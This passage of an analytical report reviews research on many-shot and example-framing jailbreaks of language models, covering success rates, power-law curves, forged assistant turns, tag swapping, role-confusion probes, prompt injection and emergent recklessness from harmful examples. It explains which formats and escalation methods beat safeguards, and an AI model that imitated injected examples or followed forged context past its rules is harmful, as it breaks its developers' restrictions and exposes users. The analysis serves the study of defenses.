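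To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges. The attack success rate varied with the length of the prompt, not the number of exchanges. The topic made little consistent difference either, and contrary to Anthropic's finding, a varied set did no better overall than sets on a single topic. Kim and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their examples came from public datasets, whereas Anthropic generated new ones with a model that lacked refusal training. If the chat models had already been trained on the public examples during safety training, the examples might have had less effect.

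Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful exchanges with harmless ones. The attacks worked as well as before, or better, most clearly on the Llama models. Ordinary prose, meaningless dummy text and a single repeated exchange also worked. None of the accounts so far easily explains these results. Under Wei and colleagues' theory, a polite answer to an innocent question is no evidence for the harmful source. Under Chen and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning on dummy text should not teach a model to help with crime.

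After some initial comparisons, however, all of these prompts also contained an instruction designed to make the model misbehave, which Kim and colleagues call "Secret Role". When they used a safe instruction in the initial comparisons, the models mostly resisted, though somewhat less near the maximum length. The later experiments therefore show that a long stretch of almost any text can help a jailbreak already in the prompt, but not that a thousand innocent questions would get a model to answer a harmful one.

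Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning. In that model, harmful example exchanges made harmful replies more common, but harmless ones did not. Instruction tuning reversed the pattern by making the model more resistant to harmful exchanges and more vulnerable to harmless ones.

One plausible reason is that safety training had taught the model to treat a run of harmful exchanges as a warning sign. This is consistent with Meta's earlier report that it had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot prompts. Harmful examples would then encourage imitation but also make refusal more likely, while harmless filler would do neither. If so, Kim and colleagues found a second weakness, that models refuse less reliably in long prompts, but did not show that models have stopped imitating examples.

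### Narrow examples, broad changes

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a few bad answers on one subject would change a model's answers on others. Researchers first observed this effect, called emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned on narrow bad behavior. Liu and colleagues produced it with a prompt alone.

Researchers gave a model eight pieces of reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, in two versions. One version presented the advice as an assistant's answers in example exchanges, and the other presented the same words as extracts from documents for the model to consult. The researchers then asked the model 64 questions, many of them on unrelated matters, and had another model score each answer for harmfulness and coherence. Human raters who did not know which version had produced an answer broadly agreed with the scores.

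On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with the example exchanges than with the documents for financial advice, and almost 32 points higher for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap hardly shrank when Liu and colleagues removed every question connected to money, danger, medicine or crime. In one case, the model answered a question about feeling isolated after moving abroad by advising that the person's social support be cut off to make them sink or swim. When the same financial or sporting tips were quoted as documents, the model gave sensible suggestions about language lessons and meeting people.

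Question-and-answer pairs had no effect when the prompt labelled them as bad examples or as other people's cases, so the layout was not responsible. An explicit instruction to continue in the same manner raised the rate from 3.9% to 52.3% for a log of assistant answers, and from zero to 68% for documents. The same instruction had no effect when the material was harmless advice of matching length. On this model, then, a broad change required both harmful content and an invitation to continue it.

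That seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding about dummy text, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model would comply with a harmful request under a malicious instruction, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it would become reckless when answering an innocent question. It may be that length alone can weaken a model's refusal, but that its character changes only when it has something to imitate.

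The result also applies loosely to the novelist and the moderator, though the experiment involved bad advice and not erotica. A moderator who supplies insults for labelling presents other people's words as material to judge, much like the cases that had no effect on Gemini. The novelist who pastes in three love scenes and asks for a fourth in the same style is closer to the documents with an instruction to continue. Those documents worked at least as well as a log of assistant answers, which supports the earlier guess that it would matter little whether she presented the scenes as her own or as an assistant's.

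Models differ in how much the source of earlier text affects whether they follow it. Liu and colleagues put the same harmful answers either in the assistant's previous turns or in the output of a software tool, and added an instruction to continue. Gemini followed both. xAI's Grok 4.1 followed the assistant's turns in 35.2% of cases for finance and 19% for sports, but followed the tool's output less than 2% of the time. Anyone who treats examples as just evidence, or just training data, has to explain why the same words influence Grok so much less when a tool supplies them.

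Several models showed no gap between examples and documents, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. These models might still produce a particular restricted text if the examples were aimed at it, since that is easier to achieve than a broad change. But the results do show that susceptibility to examples is not a fixed property of language models. Even on Gemini, the financial examples had their largest effect when there were two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer prompts as the model began to refuse.

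## How many examples it takes

The two studies that established the technique found very different numbers. Wei and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 81% on OpenAI's GPT-4 with 20 examples. Anthropic reported that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 and that 256 worked consistently. Both models date from 2023, and their developers have replaced them several times since. The old counts are still useful because they show how the effect grows with the number of examples, and newer figures are hard to interpret without them.

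### Two early counts

Wei and colleagues took their test requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, and from HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. For the examples, they picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and obtained harmful answers by attacking Vicuna, a small open model, with an automated method. They did this three times and averaged the results. They checked the AdvBench answers with their three-part check (phrases, a second model and a person) and the HarmBench answers with that benchmark's own judging model.

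The table shows the attack success rates that Wei and colleagues measured. A dash means the examples did not fit in the model's context window.

| Examples | Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 79% | 55% |
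| 20 | – | – | 81% | 65% |

The small open models began answering restricted requests after fewer examples than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 answered only 1% of AdvBench requests with five examples, but 79% with 15. On HarmBench it answered 65% with examples and 11% without any, so the examples account for about 54 percentage points.

For its main test, Anthropic had its helpful-only model write about 10,000 questions, in four categories, that developers' usage policies would rule out. Claude 2.0 judged its own replies, using about a dozen hand-labelled replies as a guide to classify each new one as a refusal or as potentially harmful. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. To vary the number of examples before each final question, the researchers cut one long run of examples to different lengths.

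| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded figures are all multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% is probably a single reply. With up to eight examples, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer at most about three times in 256. The rates climbed quickly after 16 examples and were still climbing at 205, where the longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens. "Consistently" overstates these results, since Claude 2.0 still resisted most of the violent and hateful requests at 205 examples. The word better fits the company's tests of personality and insults, where the rates came much closer to 100%.

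### Why the counts differ

In both studies, five examples had almost no effect, whether on GPT-4 or Claude 2.0. With around 15 examples, GPT-4 answered 79% of the AdvBench requests, while Claude 2.0, with 16, answered between 0% and 6%, depending on the category.

The most likely explanation is that Claude 2.0 was harder to jailbreak. PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another model answers it, succeeded on 39% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4 and 2% with Claude 2.0. No other method in HarmBench's published results did better than 2% on Claude 2.0.

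A separate group at Anthropic also ran example framing on HarmBench, using its own code, to check the main findings. It used 200 requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The examples were harmful answers that various models had given during HarmBench's original evaluation. Claude 2.0 complied with none of the requests when asked directly and with 31% when given 128 examples. That is less than half of GPT-4's 65% with 20 examples, but Wei and colleagues describe their set of requests as including copyright requests and requests with added context, both of which Anthropic left out.

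Colleagues at the same company did this replication, so it guards against coding errors more than against shared assumptions. Anthropic also warns against treating the low rates in some categories as a sign of resistance. The categories with the lowest rates had the fewest requests in HarmBench and so supplied the fewest examples to the prompts.

In one other experiment that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 the same test, Anthropic asked five models yes-or-no questions designed to reveal psychopathic traits, after examples in which an assistant gave the psychopathic answer. About 128 examples were enough to make all five give that answer close to 100% of the time. Some may have reached that level much sooner than others, so the models aren't necessarily equally susceptible, but the result suggests that Claude 2.0's advantage was that it took more examples to change its answers.

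Differences between judges can badly distort such comparisons. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. Requests in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time under a keyword check but 2.7% of the time when a Qwen3 model judged the content, probably because confused replies pass the keyword check.

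Neither of the two early studies relied on keywords alone, so the judge probably explains little of this gap. Anthropic compared GPT-4's verdicts with HarmBench's own labels on 200,000 replies, and the two agreed on 91%. Where they disagreed, HarmBench's label was harsher 77% of the time. Switching judges would therefore have changed the overall success rate on those replies by about five percentage points, whereas the gap at 15 examples is more than 70 points.

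The length of the examples doesn't explain the gap either. Kim and colleagues found that success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of exchanges, so a few very long examples might work as well as many short ones. But Wei and colleagues fitted 15 examples into a window of 4,096 tokens, which is at most about 270 tokens each. Anthropic's longest prompts averaged roughly 300 tokens per exchange, so the gap is as wide in tokens as in examples.

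### The insult test

The measurement closest to vulgar text comes from the test in which Claude 2.0 picked up an abusive tone from examples. Anthropic collected 568 harmless questions that people had written for an earlier project, such as requests for advice on cooking or buying a guitar. It had its helpful-only model answer them with abuse, much of it obscene, and checked by hand that each answer contained an insult.

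About eight of these exchanges were enough to make more than half of Claude 2.0's replies insulting, and it took 256 to pass 90%. In the main test, eight examples had produced harmful answers from Claude 2.0 at most about 1% of the time, so it was far easier to change the tone of its replies than to get it to help with something dangerous.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. The model has a reason to refuse a request for help with fraud, however many examples come before it. A question about guitars is harmless, so the examples only have to overcome the model's tendency to be polite.

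The standard for counting a reply was also lenient. Claude 2.0 judged whether any section of the reply was "rude, mean or irreverent", and one cheeky remark would be enough. Some replies that met this standard at eight examples may have been much milder than the abuse in the prompt.

Later examples each added far less to the rate than early ones did. The first eight took it past 50%, and the next 248 added about 40 points. Anthropic describes the rate as rising with no obvious sign of diminishing returns, which is true on a chart where each step along the axis doubles the number of examples.

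The test has two limits as a guide to vulgar text. First, the example replies combined swearing with contempt for the user, and Claude 2.0 may have picked up one more readily than the other. Second, nobody in the test asked for rudeness, whereas a user who wants a vulgar monologue asks for it. Asking directly could make the model more willing to write it, since many such requests are within the rules, or could prompt a refusal that the guitar question would not.

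### A curve for the number of examples

Claude 2.0's success rates barely moved between one example and eight, but the negative log-likelihood of restricted answers can register an effect that early. On every test, Anthropic found that it fell along the same kind of curve, a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability that the model gives to the restricted answer, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over many requests and many sets of examples. C sets the level of the curve and, if K is zero, equals the negative log-likelihood after one example. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches as examples are added. If K were 0.5, the typical probability of the restricted answer could never exceed 0.61.

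When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log(−E[log P]) = log C − α log n

This is why C goes by the name of intercept and α by the name of slope.

An invented example shows how differently the two behave. Suppose K is zero, C is 12 and α is 0.4. The table also shows what happens if a developer raises C by half, to 18, or halves α, to 0.2. The probabilities are typical values, converted back from the average logarithm.

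| | C = 12, α = 0.4 | C = 18, α = 0.4 | C = 12, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at 1 example | 0.000006 | 0.00000002 | 0.000006 |
| Probability at 16 examples | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Probability at 256 examples | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Examples needed to reach 0.27 | 256 | about 705 | about 65,000 |

With the higher intercept, the restricted answer is about 400 times less probable after one example than in the original case, but an attacker needs fewer than three times as many examples to bring the probability back to 0.27. Halving the slope makes no difference after one example, but it squares the number of examples needed to reach 0.27, from 256 to 65,536.

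At 300 tokens per exchange, 705 examples take about 210,000 tokens, which fits easily in a one-million-token window. The 65,000 examples would take about 20 million, far more than the window holds. A lower slope can therefore make the attack impractical, while a higher intercept only makes it longer. This matters because training mostly changed the intercept in Anthropic's experiments.

### Reading the curve with care

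The invented case treats P as the probability of the restricted behavior itself. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, where a single word is the behavior. It doesn't work for longer replies, because Anthropic summed the negative log-likelihoods of every token in one particular answer, which makes P the probability of that exact answer. In the main test, the sums were in the hundreds.

If the total for a page of text falls from 500 to 480, that exact page becomes almost 500 million times more probable, but the model still has practically no chance of writing it word for word. Countless other pages would break the same rule, and the curve doesn't track them. For a scene or a monologue, the curve therefore shows that examples have an effect and how that effect grows, but one can't convert it into a success rate.

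The formula also breaks down for a prompt with no examples, where n^(−α) becomes infinite. In an appendix, Anthropic proposes a version that behaves better at the low end:

C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new constant, n_c, is roughly the number of examples at which the curve starts to follow a power law. With no examples, the value is finite and equals C + K. This version fitted the psychopathy results well even for small numbers of examples, although the company concedes that the extra adjustable constant may be the only reason. Arora and colleagues' rival curves fitted about equally well, so the power law is a convenient summary of the data, and there is little reason to trust forecasts far beyond the measured range.

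Anthropic also tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, including logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer again fell as a power of the number of examples. If learning both kinds of task relies on the same mechanism in the network, a developer can't easily stop a model from learning bad behavior from a prompt without making it worse at learning useful tasks.

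The shared curve is only modest evidence for that, since different mechanisms can produce the same curve. The harmless tests also used a model without chat training, so they can't be used to compare how chat training affects the two kinds of learning.

### Larger models

Anthropic compared models of different sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach the same probability of a restricted answer, and that probability rose faster as examples were added. Larger models are generally better at picking up a task from examples, and these examples demonstrated giving restricted answers.

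The company's own appendix complicates this. It describes tests on an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, that used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs, and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. On both sets, a formula with two separate parts fitted well:

negative log-likelihood = C₁(1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂(1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

The first part of the formula depends only on the number of examples, n, and the second only on the number of parameters, N. The exponent α₁ is the same for every model size, so on these tasks larger models started from a better level but learned from examples no faster than small ones. The formula failed on the psychopathy test. Whether size affects the slope or only the level seems to depend on the task, so the finding about larger models is less general than the main text suggests.

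Comparisons between companies show the opposite pattern. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 took more examples to get past than the small open models did, and newer commercial models are also more resistant than small open ones. But commercial models also differ in their safety training, which may well matter more than size. Only a comparison within one family, where the models have similar training, comes close to isolating the effect of size.

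### Newer models

Chen and colleagues tested four newer models in 2026 while developing a defence. The figures below are for the models without that defence, after 32 harmful example exchanges. LlamaGuard-3, a classifier, labelled the replies as safe or unsafe.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.1% |
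| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% |

GPT-4 answered 81% of AdvBench requests after 20 examples, while GPT-4o answered about 10% after 32. The two tests used different examples and judges, but a drop that large probably reflects a real improvement in resisting few-shot prompts. The improvement was narrow, because GPT-4o still answered 46% of HarmBench requests and every AdvBench request when an attacker escalated gradually over several turns.

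The number of examples behind some of these figures is uncertain. The table in Chen and colleagues' paper gives 32 for all of them, but in their text on longer prompts, Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The table's rate for Qwen at 32 examples is almost twice the rate in the text, possibly because the table lists each model's highest rate. If that also holds for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they needed more than 32 examples to reach even 10%.

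The comparison also has no column for direct requests, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed. On HarmBench, the older GPT-4 complied with 11% of requests without any examples, so GPT-4o's 10.2% might just be a similar baseline. On AdvBench, GPT-4's rate without examples was 0%, so the examples are a more plausible cause there.

Adding examples had little effect on two other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a success rate of 10.7% at 256 examples and DeepSeek-V3 reached 12.1%, while Claude 2.0 had reached between 39% and 73% with 205. A rate that stays this low could come from a higher intercept, a lower slope or a floor above zero. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these, which matters because a long enough prompt would overcome a higher intercept but not a floor.

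A 10% rate is also less reassuring if a user can try again. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, ten attempts at a request will produce at least one harmful reply 65% of the time. Trying again makes no difference if the model always answers the same tenth of the requests and never answers the rest. Nguyen and colleagues show that repetition can matter a great deal. They drew 100 replies to each unchanged request, and half of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when Qwen3 was the judge, while all of them did under keyword matching. They recommend that researchers report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

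This comparison includes no models released in 2026. Liu and colleagues tested some 2026 models, but for recklessness on innocent questions, not for compliance with forbidden requests. Researchers have also found ways to make the technique work with fewer examples, so the counts here are not minimums.

### The missing figures on sexual text

These experiments provide very little evidence about sexual text. In the main test on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's description of "regulated content" mentions drugs and gambling but not pornography. The other three categories cover violence and hate, deception, and discrimination. None of the six categories in the company's HarmBench run is sexual content, and the closest is harassment and bullying. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as covering behavior such as violence, illegal activities, cyber abuse and hate speech, and they don't report results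 for any category separately.

In Anthropic's main test, the curves for the four categories had similar slopes even though their content was very different. If sexual text followed the same pattern, the main unknown would be where its curve starts. The tests of plain requests showed that the starting point depends heavily on the model and the request, so no single number of examples could describe every case.

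Sexual content involving minors may be a separate case. If OpenAI has succeeded in filtering abuse material out of its training data, the power law for such requests would have a high floor, K, that no number of examples could get below. Models that already write explicit scenes about adults are less likely to have such a floor for adult content.

A study of erotic text would also need a more careful judge than any of these experiments used. A judge that checked only for refusals would count OpenAI's suggestive train story as a successful attack, although it is exactly the kind of response the rules require.

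## Are examples harder to refuse than a direct request?

With enough examples in the prompt, 2023 models such as Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 answered many requests that they refused when asked directly. These results don't explain why a model that can recognise a bad request is more likely to answer it when the prompt contains more bad material.

The argument that examples are harder to refuse in principle, and not only on those particular models, has five premises:

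1. The last message can be harmless by itself, because the examples carry what the user wants.
2. An example commands nothing, so rules that rank instructions by their author do not plainly cover it.
3. A model cannot verify who wrote the assistant's earlier turns.
4. Ordinary prompts have the same form, so a rule against the form would block honest work.
5. For erotic and vulgar text, permission depends on the reader and the purpose, which the text may not show.

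All five contain some truth, but some of them explain much less than they seem to.

### A harmless last message

In a direct request, the request itself is objectionable, but example framing can move the objectionable content into the examples. In Anthropic's insult test, the model answered a question about buying a guitar with abuse when the prompt contained a few abusive exchanges, though the question alone was harmless. Similarly, the novelist can ask for a fourth scene in the same style without using an explicit word.

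Most of the measured attacks did not work this way. In Wei and colleagues' tests and in Anthropic's main test, the final request was openly harmful, and the model refused the same kind of request when it came without examples. The premise can help explain how examples change a model's tone, or why Gemini gave reckless answers to innocent questions, but it can't explain why GPT-4 complied with harmful requests from AdvBench.

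Even when the last message is harmless, the model can still read the rest of the prompt. A short request for a "steamy" story might mean a kiss or something graphic, and the model has to guess. Twenty finished scenes make the intended meaning much clearer. If a checker detects a single restricted exchange only 30% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it would detect at least one of eight exchanges 94% of the time and at least one of twenty 99.9% of the time.

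In practice, a checker's mistakes are correlated. A checker that accepts one mildly explicit scene will probably accept nineteen more like it. So the extra text helps the checker less with borderline material, which includes a good deal of erotica, than with blatant material.

Kim and colleagues' Llama results and Gemini's refusals on longer prompts suggest that models may sometimes react to this visible evidence themselves. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, however, clearly tended to imitate the examples instead of refusing.

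The premise is therefore a good argument against any safeguard that checks only the last message, but it has little force against one that checks the whole prompt.

### Authority and evidence

OpenAI's ranking of instructions exists to settle conflicts between them, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains.

The Model Spec sets out the procedure. The model first gathers candidate instructions, which are those in the Spec itself and those in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each one gets the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any candidate that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, that a later one at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority, and the model should ignore them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority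 to them. (Taken literally, that would have the model ignore its own earlier replies, so the sentence presumably concerns instructions found in such text.)

This procedure hardly applies to a run of example exchanges. A transcript in which an assistant writes an explicit scene describes something that supposedly happened rather than giving an order. The invented user turns do contain requests, but these have only a user's authority, as does the final request.

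Earlier text can affect a reply through its authority, which decides whether someone may change a rule, or as evidence of what the user wants and what sort of conversation this is. Text without authority can still have a lot of legitimate influence. If a user pastes in three of her old emails, all in French, and asks for a fourth, the emails have no authority, but the model should probably write in French. OpenAI requires such inferences, telling the model to consider contextual cues and user history when it interprets an instruction and, if it can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant.

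But evidence of what a user wants does not lift a restriction. The rule against explicit scenes applies to what the model writes, whatever came before it. Twenty examples may show that the user would like a twenty-first, but a direct request shows this even more clearly. This objection seems right as a reading of the rules above the level of a guideline.

Swearing remains the difficult case, because examples might count as the contextual cue that overrides a guideline. It is unclear whether they do, since the Model Spec says that developers and users can override a guideline by implication, and an invented assistant turn is formally a message from neither, even though one of them inserted it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, unsupported premises, outdated guidance and clarity about what the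 model can do, along with a few unspecified small changes. None of the specified changes concerns authority levels or quoted text.

The claim that examples are harder to refuse than a direct request is much stronger as a description of how models behave than as a claim about what the rules allow. Next-token prediction does not distinguish evidence of what comes next from authority to permit it. In Wei and colleagues' theory, a compliant answer raises the odds of further compliance by the same factor whether or not anyone had the right to permit it. Developers have to train models to make this distinction, and the research on how well this works is discouraging.

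Wallace and colleagues proposed such training in 2024 and called it an instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that later studies moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. Those studies used explicit instructions, which the hierarchy was designed to handle. Models are unlikely to do better with examples, where the hierarchy gives them less guidance.

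### Who wrote the assistant's turns

The Model Spec describes a message in the assistant role as text "sampled from the language model", but also says that developers may send assistant messages that the model never generated. So the label marks a message's position in the conversation and doesn't guarantee who wrote it.

Programming interfaces allow this for practical reasons. The developer's program resends the conversation, so it can also edit it. Developers may want to shorten a long history to save tokens, continue a conversation that began with a different model, or write sample replies. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a study of whether models protect confidential instructions, notes that the assistant role holds the model's previous replies and occasionally few-shot examples written by the application's author. People who use the finished product typically don't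 see this structure.

Consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai don't support invented conversation histories, which Anthropic counted as one of the two most important limitations of its attack.

The model can't verify who wrote a turn, but the company often could. A consumer service can keep a record of its model's replies. A programming interface could attach to each reply a code computed with a secret key, then check the code when the reply came back. Invented or altered turns would fail the check, and the company could reject them or mark them as supplied by the developer.

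Rejecting them would break few-shot prompts and edited histories for everyone, although Anthropic's removal of prefill shows that a company will sometimes withdraw a feature its customers use. Marking them would be much less disruptive, but it would help only if the mark affected the model's response.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

There is reason to doubt that a company could detect the attack by looking for long runs of user and assistant tags. Anthropic considered this defense and tested whether the attack needed those tags. Using the insult exchanges, it tried swapping the two tags so that the abusive replies carried the user's label, translating the tags into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer".

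Changing the prompt format moved the intercept substantially but left the slope much the same. The new formats seemed to make the attack more effective. Anthropic suggests this may be because the altered prompts were unlike the conversations used in safety training.

The swapped version might have a simpler explanation. Safety training mostly restrains what the model writes as the assistant, and after the swap the abusive reply was in a turn labeled as the user's. That wouldn't explain the other two formats, which kept the speakers in their usual order.

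The experiment tested only one behavior, on Claude 2.0, and measured the probability of particular abusive replies rather than how often the model was abusive. Still, it gives little support to the idea that correct labels keep the model's behavior stable. It also makes the restriction in consumer apps look less effective, since a model that learns equally fast from unofficial labels does not depend on the official ones.

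### Telling roles apart by style

Ye and colleagues offer a more recent explanation of why labels matter so little. They built "role probes", simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. To train the probes, they took passages of ordinary web text and tagged each one in turn as system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool output. The words were identical in every version, so the probes could only learn the effect of the tags.

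The researchers then ran the probes on conversations. In a short exchange about gardening, the passages of private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, the passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

The pattern held when Ye and colleagues tested four open models on 200 real conversations. User-style text labeled as tool output still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never above 20% as tool output. They conclude that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, and follow the style when it conflicts with the label.

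Models were more likely to obey a command that registered more strongly as user text. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get a model to obey a command hidden in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

If a model can't use labels to distinguish its user from a web page, a label reading "supplied by the developer" may not help much. The probes are therefore good evidence for the premise, but they apply only imperfectly to example framing. Ye and colleagues list Anthropic's attack as a case of the user imitating the assistant's history, but they tested other attacks and leave open whether their explanation covers other families of attack.

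Style should also sometimes help the defender, when the examples don't sound like the model. A string of obscenities about guitars does not sound like Claude, so if Claude 2.0 had recognised its own turns purely by style, it should have treated the abuse as someone else's writing. Instead, it copied the tone. Something else must have contributed, possibly the regular alternation of question and reply, as Anthropic's experiment with "banana" and "orange" tags suggests.

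Some models do take labels into account. In Liu and colleagues' tests, labels clearly affected Grok 4.1, but this didn't protect it, because it relied on the assistant label, the one a developer can forge. Ye and colleagues tested only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may separate the roles better.

### Honest prompts of the same form

A shop that builds a customer-service assistant might start every conversation with five invented exchanges about late parcels to set the tone. A ban on invented exchanges would prevent this, and a limit on their number would stop people from giving a model hundreds of worked examples. Both rules seem unlikely, because Anthropic recommends examples to its own customers.

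Training the model to be suspicious of the form has a subtler drawback. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to distrust forged reasoning, but can't tell it from its own, has to distrust all reasoning, which defeats the purpose of having any. They expect the same problem for every role. A model trained to discount invented assistant replies would then discount its genuine ones too. It might ignore its earlier agreement to keep answers short, or contradict advice it gave a few minutes before.

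The weakness of this premise is that a safeguard does not have to target the few-shot format. It can check the content of the assistant's turns, and five polite replies about parcels contain nothing restricted. A helpline's examples are harder to judge because the callers may describe violence in detail, but the replies are calm and acceptable, so a check that reads replies separately from requests could let them through. The moderator's twenty insults would also pass, because the outputs paired with them are only labels.

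Honest prompts that use examples are at real risk of refusal only when the example *answers* look restricted. Such a prompt might come from a translator working on crude dialogue, or from a researcher who needs sample insults to train a classifier. These people have a legitimate complaint, but they are a small fraction of those who use examples.

Training may not be able to weaken the effect of bad examples without also weakening the effect of good ones. This is less of a problem for a separate filter, which may make other mistakes but doesn't change the model's ability to learn from examples.

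### What the text does not show about its reader

A model can't determine a reader's age from three explicit example scenes in a prompt, but it can't determine it from a direct request either. Uncertainty about age therefore explains why erotic text is hard to police, but doesn't by itself explain why examples should be harder to refuse.

To explain why examples would be harder to refuse than a direct request, the argument must also claim that they create a false appearance of permission. If an assistant has apparently written three explicit scenes already, a reader might assume that something earlier, such as an age check or the developer's instructions, had allowed them. A direct request has no such history. Its author can claim to be an adult writing a novel, but the model can discount that claim. With a transcript, the model may infer permission without anyone claiming it.

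Under the rules, that conclusion is mistaken, because a reply that breaks a rule does not suspend the rule for the next reply. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, but adds that this assumption must never override higher-ranking instructions.

Examples can also help users show that a request is legitimate. Three chapters with a plot and developed characters are better evidence of an artistic context than the words "this is for a novel". A model that was more likely to refuse whenever examples contained sexual text would sometimes refuse the users who had given it the most reason to help. With swearing, examples are often only a convenience, because a user can usually get the same result by asking.

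Examples are no harder to refuse than a direct request when the content is banned absolutely. No reader, purpose or product makes sexual content involving minors acceptable, so it doesn't matter that the text leaves those facts out. In one of the Model Spec's worked cases, a system message, which outranks anything from a developer or user, tells the model that it is in a testing mode and should ignore every safety policy. The user then asks for a sexual story about a school pupil, and the approved reply is a one-sentence refusal. An invented transcript has less authority than a system message, so it can't permit this content either.

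Under such a ban, examples should be easier to refuse than a direct request, because each one is more evidence of what the user wants. The remaining uncertainty is about facts in the text, such as the age of a character the author never describes. The premise that examples are harder to refuse still partly holds for slurs against protected groups, because context matters there even though nobody can lift the rule.

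### Short prompts

Anthropic judged that the training of the time, which combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning, was sufficient against the technique when it used only a few examples, and failed only in long context windows. In its main test, eight examples or fewer had almost no effect on Claude 2.0, which supports this view.

Wei and colleagues got past GPT-4's restrictions with prompts far shorter than Anthropic's longest. This may contradict Anthropic's claim about short prompts, but the company doesn't define "short". Its own insult test conflicts with the claim more clearly, since about eight exchanges were often enough to change Claude 2.0's tone.

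The judgment is therefore most convincing for requests for dangerous help, at least on Claude 2.0, and least convincing for tone, which includes most vulgar text.

### Escalation over several turns

In 2024, example framing succeeded against Claude 2.0 on HarmBench about 15 times as often as the best published alternative. By 2026, it was well behind other attacks on two newer commercial models. Chen and colleagues compared it with gradual escalation over several real turns and with X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack. The table shows attack success rates without any added defence, as judged by LlamaGuard-3.

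| Model | Test set | Example exchanges | Gradual escalation | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.1% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HarmBench | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AdvBench | 10.2% | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HarmBench | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 74.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
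| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AdvBench | 43.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gradual escalation succeeded about 4.5 to 10 times as often as example exchanges. On the two small open models, it succeeded at most about a quarter more often, and X-Teaming did slightly worse than examples on one of the four tests. The developers of the commercial models seem to have defended against example framing much better than against misuse that develops over a conversation.

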